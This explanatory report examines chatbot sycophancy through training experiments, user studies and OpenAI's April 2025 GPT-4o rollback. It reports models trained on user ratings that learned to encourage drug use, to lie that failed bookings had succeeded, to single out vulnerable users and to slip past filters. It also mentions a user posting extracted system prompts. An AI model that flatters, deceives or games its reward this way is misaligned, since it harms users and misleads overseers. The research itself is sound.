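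The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each set of criteria and on a matching set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The gap was only 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and was still growing when training ended. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points. But the researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

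A company can also make a chatbot more sycophantic without training it. Many assistants store facts about their users and insert them into later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile made little difference. The user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

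These profiles were synthetic and more explicit than a real chatbot's memory might be, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. Still, a company that promises to test for sycophancy before release should run the test with memory on. Otherwise, the company could approve a model that behaves worse with the users it has the most information about.

### Training on users' own feedback

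Paid raters usually judge conversations between a chatbot and someone else. Those conversations contain no information about the raters, so the model can learn only what pleases raters on average. Users rate their own conversations, in which they may have revealed a great deal about themselves. User ratings are also free, which makes them attractive to companies. OpenAI used thumbs-up data in training its April 2025 update.

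Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained it to produce more of what had earned good ratings and less of what had earned bad ones. They did this in four settings:

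- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
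- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree even with extreme views.

The original model almost never did this, although it gave some bad advice in the third setting and often agreed with users' political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

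Because most people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the team reports that the result also held without such explicit descriptions. Treating these users differently earned the highest total reward, so the model learned to do it without being told to look for vulnerable people.

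The obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers first added standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, but harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely fell. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, which a user is much less likely to notice than a missing ticket. In one example, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

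Standard tests also missed much of the damage. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding safety examples made models look better on these benchmarks without fixing their behaviour. A company that relied on such tests could release a model that manipulates its most vulnerable users. To catch this, it would have to examine conversations like those in its training data, including some with people who show signs of dependence.

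Williams and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated users rather than real people, and wrote the instructions that made those users reward bad behaviour. They call their setup for advice about harmful activities unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn if some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users do.

### Can training remove sycophancy?

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty for any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the boiling-water example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the raters' preference and leaves the model agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before training. A larger penalty would reduce agreement below that level. However, developers would need an automatic detector of false agreement, and a model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The team proved that its penalty changes the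 trained model as little as possible, but did not test it. Sharma and colleagues tested a simpler correction. They added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored, and the reward model then selected less sycophantic replies.

Another approach is to train the model on better examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Teams of five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For sycophancy,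 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

The best methods improved scores on all ten problems, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and also worked on larger models. Model fees are about $4 an hour per agent and less than $1,000 for a full run. But in two runs on sycophancy that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

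The study also covered only factual sycophancy, and even for that, a better test score was not reliable evidence of improvement. When the researchers required more original methods, the winning method for sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, which matters because companies keep updating their models. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers took a model partway through its development and trained it on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and didn't carry over to realistic chat tests. The experiment wasn't specifically about sycophancy. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly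 needs to study its models' internal workings to predict how training will affect whether they behave as intended. Until developers can predict such effects reliably, companies should repeat their sycophancy tests after each update.

Training experiments can establish cause because researchers can change the reward while keeping the rest of training the same. But they can't show how much weight a company gives its users' ratings, or whether it would release a more honest model that people used less. A partial fix, at least for factual sycophancy, costs little to develop. A company may lose more money after release, if users miss the flattery and use the model less.

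## Experiments with users: do people prefer chatbots that flatter them?

Researchers have tested whether people would miss flattery by giving them chatbots that flatter to different degrees and asking which they liked. Two experiments from 2026 appear to conflict. In one, people preferred a flattering chatbot to a critical one, but in the other, they liked a chatbot slightly less when it flattered them more than usual.

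### How often chatbots and people take the user's side

The first experiment is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* paper that Perry's commentary accompanied. Before recruiting anyone, the team measured how often 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. A language model sorted the replies. The endorsement rate is the share of replies that endorsed the action, among those that explicitly endorsed or rejected it.

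| What the models answered | Number | Endorsed by humans | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The study's best-known finding, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, is easy to misread. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points for individual models on general advice. Since humans endorsed the user 39% of the time, the models did so about 2 to 2.4 times as often.

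The Reddit posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In one post, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". Endorsement rates on these posts ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen.

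The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the team chose only posts where the forum had blamed the writer. The endorsement rate ignores noncommittal replies, which were the majority. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests took a clear side. The 87% therefore covers only replies that took a side.

*Science* later published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng accepted that the experiments showed cause and effect but questioned the human baseline. Meng argued that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026).

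Cheng and colleagues concede in their published response that no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defend comparing chatbots with strangers who have no stake in the quarrel, since many users see chatbots as neutral. They also got similar results with judgments from paid online workers. It is still unknown whether a user's friends would be as lenient as a chatbot. Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter *too much*, but it doesn't affect the experiments with users, which compare one chatbot with another.

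### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels posted on Reddit, in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it.

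In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after flattery than after criticism.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, supposed writer varied | Own conflict, live chat |
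|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, flattery made people 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They still rated the flattering chatbot higher on every measure. The effects were smaller than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own conflicts and are harder to sway.

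Flattery swayed people's judgment just as much when the reply had a machine-like tone or when they were told an AI had written it. People trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but because flattery still swayed them, an "AI-generated" label would give users little protection. Flattery probably had this effect partly because the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

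Almost all of these results are feelings or intentions. The team didn't follow participants to see whether they apologised to anyone, and the wish to return was an answer on a questionnaire. The closest thing to behaviour is an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After criticism, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after flattery. The difference is large, but writing an apology in a study is easier than delivering one. The conflicts were also fairly minor. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose such conflicts to avoid distressing participants.

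A bigger limitation is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The team found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so it compared endorsement with disapproval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from people liking flattery and how much from their disliking disapproval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a test with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured whether people felt they were in the right. But it suggests that part of their effect came from the critical chatbot prompting people to think again.

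People still preferred flattery when they could compare it with a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal problem to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half preferred one of the less flattering chatbots, so a company that offered only a neutral one would disappoint many users but not all.

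### When a chatbot flatters more than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann studied how chatbots affect people's decisions. In March 2026, they had 1,510 US adults make ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. They took the tasks from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick ones that would favour a particular result.

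Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided with no chat, after talking to a normal chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Everyone experienced all three conditions on different tasks, and the chats lasted about three minutes.

Suppose one person is inclined to send the stranger very little and another is inclined to send a lot. If a chatbot only reinforces what people already think, the first will send even less after a chat and the second even more. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices vary:

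gap = average choice of those leaning towards more − average choice of those leaning towards less

| | Chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Normal chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The normal chatbot was sycophantic, but it narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change in most individual tasks was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect compared with no chat.

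People with different values may have good reason to give away different amounts, so agreement isn't always an improvement. But the normal chatbot also made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

Most experts didn't expect the normal chatbot to bring people together. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, to forecast the results. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82% expected it to push people further apart, and only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did. Senior researchers were about as likely as others to expect people to move apart. The survey drew attention to sycophancy before asking for the forecast, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

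A likely explanation is that biased advice can still be informative. More than a third of the normal chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and people's choices converged more when it raised more opposing arguments or objective facts. Users who expect a chatbot to agree with them may also give its agreement little weight, as employers do with glowing references. This would explain why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less.

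But users can't correct for evidence they never see. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot hindered them about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. People who received unbiased examples found the rule nearly five times as often. The normal chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment probably helped by bringing up things people hadn't considered, which a chatbot doesn't do if it only supplies examples that fit the user's guess.

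Conlon and Schwardmann also measured whether people liked the extra flattery. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The choices are therefore better evidence than a stated wish to return.

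The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again (the average for all the chatbots was 65%), though the evidence for this last difference is weak. The choice of model mattered more, as people were more than 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o. A company can therefore gain more users by making its chatbot better than by making it more flattering, at least for tasks like these.

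### Do people like roughly the flattery they already get?

Both experiments' findings may be right, because they compare different amounts of flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred roughly the commercial amount to much less, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred roughly the commercial amount to more. Users' approval may rise with flattery up to about the present level and then flatten or fall a little.

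*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared chatbots' test results with users' ratings. Naveed and Fain made four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-5.4-mini, each with different instructions. They ran standard tests on each version, including how often it gave correct answers after a simulated user repeatedly pushed back. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. The last two columns of the table show how much higher people rated each version than the accuracy-first one, on five-point scales.

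| Chatbot's instructions | Correct after pushback | Accepted the user's framing | Satisfaction | Respectfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 82% | 20% | – | – |
| None (the default) | 60% | 50% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 45% | 59% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Agree even at the expense of accuracy | 9% | 72% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

People liked the default much better than the accuracy-first version, but didn't like the more flattering versions significantly better than the default. This fits the idea that approval levels off but doesn't prove it, because only about 50 people used each version, too few to detect small differences.

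The table doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores came from separate tests and participants discussed matters of opinion. Naveed and Fain also can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. They instructed the accuracy-first version to be respectful, but people still found it less respectful than the others. If the way it disagreed was the problem, a company might be able to make its chatbot more honest without losing much approval.

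People exchanged about the same number of messages with all four versions, even though they rated some more highly than others. This was true both in the policy discussions and in a second study where 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Both studies limited the length of the conversation, though, so they are weak evidence of how long people would talk at home.

The idea is least certain for personal conflicts, where people may want flattery most. None of these experiments compared a default chatbot with a more flattering one while people discussed their own quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly considered questions about money, risk and policy. They were keener to consult a chatbot about tasks with a correct answer than about moral choices, which suggests that they wanted information. Someone who has just fallen out with a sister may want comfort instead,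 and perhaps more of it than chatbots now give.

Political conversations are a partial test of whether people prefer flattery, because people often identify with their opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, chatbots instructed to validate people made their views more extreme and more certain. People enjoyed disagreeable chatbots less and were less willing to use them again, and these chatbots didn't make people's views more moderate.

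Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. Similarly, in their own results, people could cope with the usual amount of flattery, but extra flattery had an effect. The political experiments also show that simply making a chatbot disagree is a poor remedy, since it puts people off without changing their minds.

The two main experiments also measure harm against different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compare chatbot advice with no advice. A chatbot can do well against one baseline and badly against the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the mother who read her daughter's diary has a 30% chance of apologising if she asks nobody, 35% after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and 55% after talking to one that raises her daughter's privacy. The ordinary chatbot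 helps her a little, but because it flatters her, she misses most of the benefit she could have had. In both experiments, people stayed closer to their initial positions when the chatbot flattered them more.

Finally, the two teams measured the "commercial" amount differently. Cheng and colleagues matched how often chatbots endorse a user's actions, while Conlon and Schwardmann used the balance of arguments for and against a user's leaning. A chatbot could match commercial products on one measure but not the other, so the "commercial" amount may not be exactly the same in both experiments.

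If approval does level off near the present amount of flattery, reducing flattery would lower approval much more than increasing it would. In Naveed and Fain's study, the accuracy-first chatbot scored 0.64 points lower for satisfaction than the default. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra flattery lowered enjoyment by only 0.03 points, also on a five-point scale. The first drop is about 20 times the second, although results from different studies can't be compared exactly. A company could therefore keep a promise to hold sycophancy at its present level with little loss of approval, but it could lose much more by promising a substantial reduction.

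### Do users notice flattery, and do they leave?

People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them to look for it. In one experiment by Rehani and colleagues, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference.

People may find flattery harder to recognise when they are the ones receiving it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the supposed writer of the reply, those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by flattery. Rathje and colleagues write of people's "blindness to sycophantic AI", quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Agreement is probably the hardest kind of flattery to notice,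 because people who already believe they are right will take it as good judgment.

Noticing flattery doesn't necessarily put people off. Rehani and colleagues found almost no correlation between how sycophantic a chatbot seemed and whether people intended to use it. The kind of sycophancy mattered more. People were less inclined to use chatbots that seemed fawning (a correlation of about −0.2) and more inclined to use ones that seemed excited (about 0.3), while uncritical agreement made almost no difference.

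This gives companies a reason to remove the kind of sycophancy that probably does less harm. Users will be pleased if a company cuts the gushing compliments, and the chatbot will seem more honest. But users may not reward a company at all for stopping its chatbot from agreeing that someone was right to cut off a friend.

*User Detection and Response Patterns* shows how people deal with sycophancy outside experiments. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. Some users noticed that replies always opened with praise. Others tested ChatGPT by proposing a business idea they knew was bad, pretending to be someone else, or asking the same question with the opposite slant. Some gave the same text to a rival chatbot and found that it criticised what ChatGPT had praised.

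After noticing the flattery, many people wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and about 8% of the discussion concerned such instructions. Some learned to skip the compliments. Others switched to a rival, including one user who was pleased when xAI's Grok called an offensive joke rude. Competition is supposed to discipline companies through this kind of switching, which evidently happens to some extent.

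However, the researchers classified about 10% of the discussion as positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% as negative. Some people wrote that ChatGPT's validation had helped them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. These percentages are rough, because a program estimated them from word lists. People who post on such a forum also aren't typical users, and the study relies on their own accounts of whether they left. It shows that some users would object if a company cut sycophancy and others would leave if it didn't, but not which group is larger.

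### What happens over months

A chatbot company needs to know whether people will still be using its product next year, which an hour-long experiment can't show. People might tire of compliments once they see that every idea gets them, or blame the chatbot when a plan it praised turns out to be bad. Either would make flattery less profitable than a single session suggests. But people might also grow attached to the chatbot, particularly if it remembers them, which would make flattery more profitable.

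The best evidence on longer use comes from a three-week experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. People showed no sign of tiring of flattery. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

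By the end of the experiment, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. If a chatbot makes friends seem less satisfying, people may rely on it more, which would help the company keep them as users.

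Even this experiment couldn't measure retention. The researchers paid participants and gave them a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions. Dropout was similar for all three chatbots, but the money may have kept people in the study who would otherwise have stopped using a critical chatbot.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a more suitable period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and contacted them again about a year later. About a quarter of the 439 who replied (108) had stopped using chatbots. The share among all 1,182 could be quite different, because the other 743 didn't reply. The study also didn't vary how much the chatbot flattered people, so it can't show whether flattery kept anyone using chatbots.

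A proper test would randomly assign people to a more or less flattering version of a chatbot they already use, without paying them, and count how many still used it after several months. It would need enough people to detect a small difference in monthly retention, because small differences compound. Suppose 5% of users leave an honest chatbot each month and 4% leave a flattering one. After a year, the honest chatbot would have kept 54% of its users (0.95¹²) and the flattering one 61% (0.96¹²).

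That difference would matter a lot to a company, but an experiment would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it in the first month. None of the experiments above had even 6,700 people in total. OpenAI could run such a test on a tiny fraction of its users.

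## A case from inside one company: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI gave several new versions of ChatGPT to small groups of ordinary users and checked which ones they came back to. Users returned most to a version that OpenAI withdrew days later because it flattered users too much.

OpenAI published its account of the episode on 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clear the warnings were.

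### How OpenAI came to measure returns

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

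Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of replies. ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, that site's voters were the ones who most favoured agreement when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

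GPT-4o became the default model in May 2024. One person who worked on it told Schechner and colleagues that the method produced a "wow" increase in daily users, and engineers kept using it for later updates, including the one in April 2025. Some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

### From candidate to launch

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The update included better use of users' feedback, changes to memory, more recent data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

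OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2.

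OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. The explanation is plausible, since Williams and colleagues produced much worse behaviour by training on simulated users' ratings, but OpenAI's account doesn't prove it.

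A version that staff called HH performed best in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH by hand, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

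OpenAI described a vaguer warning. By its account, some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off and some were more concerned about tone and style, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees, though, told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal review, but if it did, managers overruled a specific warning.

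OpenAI had to choose between good test results and its testers' judgement. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it had reached all users by Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and some began asking it questions meant to draw out more flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and it answered that they might be closer to that than they realised.

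These exchanges were funny, but OpenAI also found that the update validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users are less likely to post this kind of social sycophancy as a joke.

By Sunday, the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. According to versions posted by a user called Pliny and quoted in Fortune (2025), the company replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that the problem was probably a side effect of how companies train these models, not just of a few words in a prompt. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

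OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

### Why the safeguards didn't stop it

OpenAI had more safeguards than the outcome might suggest:

| Safeguard | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|
| The Model Spec, which discouraged sycophancy | No release test measured whether the model complied |
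| The main reward signal | The other changes weakened its influence |
| Separate tests of each change | Each change looked beneficial alone |
| Prepared test questions | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Launch-blocking safety tests | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | OpenAI hadn't yet made it part of the release process |
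| The A/B test | Users liked the update |
| Expert testers | OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions |

The testers were the only safeguard that detected the problem before launch, but they had only an impression to weigh against other people's numbers. A sycophancy test would have given them a number too. OpenAI was already working on one, but Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so cost and technical difficulty don't explain very well why OpenAI lacked one. Even with a test, OpenAI would have had to decide what score was bad enough to block a version that users preferred.

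The risk was not new to OpenAI. In 2020, its staff had argued over whether to let Replika, a companion app, use its technology, after some Replika users became dependent on their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI then, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

HH did well in the A/B test, even though Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly disliked extra flattery. The results may differ because Conlon and Schwardmann changed only the amount of flattery, whereas HH also differed in its memory and data, which may have attracted users. OpenAI's account includes no figures from the test, so outsiders can't tell how much of HH's advantage came from flattery.

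The rollback is good evidence that concern for its reputation can make a company change course. After only a few days of ridicule, OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well in testing. But the ridicule depended on the flattery being obvious to anyone who saw a screenshot.

### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries take those updates to include GG. A Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in February 2026 also describes GG as sycophantic.

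OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. The same training shapes a model's abilities and its behaviour, so the company couldn't restore the predecessor's behaviour without losing those gains. OpenAI put GG back into use for hundreds of millions of people a day, and the outcry died down although the problem remained.

The first signs of that problem came in March, when people wrote to Altman about astonishing conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as nobody ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters' cases can't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway, and OpenAI maintains that it is unsettled what part the chatbot played in causing the crises. But the cases do suggest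 that the most serious harm came from long private conversations, which are less likely to be publicly ridiculed than praise for a bad business idea.

OpenAI responded to the sycophancy in the spring by declaring a "code orange", an internal alert that moves staff onto an urgent problem. Schechner and colleagues report that it also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence on later models.

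### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". It removed the older models from ChatGPT the same day, without notice. This came close to the choice that tests a commitment, because a model meant to flatter less had replaced one that many people loved.

Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one post, which received 10,000 upvotes, crediting GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers cancelled. Within a day, on 8 August, Altman wrote that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison, 2025). By 12 August, all paying users had it back.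 Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman conceded OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o's qualities. He later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

The revolt had causes other than a demand for flattery. Altman said the system that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question broke down on launch day, which made the model seem "way dumber", according to MacRumors (2025). Some users had lost a model that their work depended on. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) reports that users also complained of short answers and tighter prompt limits, and that some suspected cost-cutting. The reaction might have been much milder if OpenAI had released an equally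 reserved GPT-5 that worked properly and kept the old models available for a few months.

OpenAI also gave in only partly. It brought back GPT-4o as an option for paying users but kept GPT-5 as the default for everyone else. Most users therefore still had the less effusive model, even though a vocal minority disliked it.

OpenAI then tried to make the new models more likeable. It promised a warmer GPT-5 within days, and by the autumn users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Later versions added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These options could help users who want blunt answers, but they also let users who want reassurance choose more of it. Tests could show whether the "friendly" ChatGPT only sounds kinder or also agrees with users more.

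### Why GPT-4o finally went

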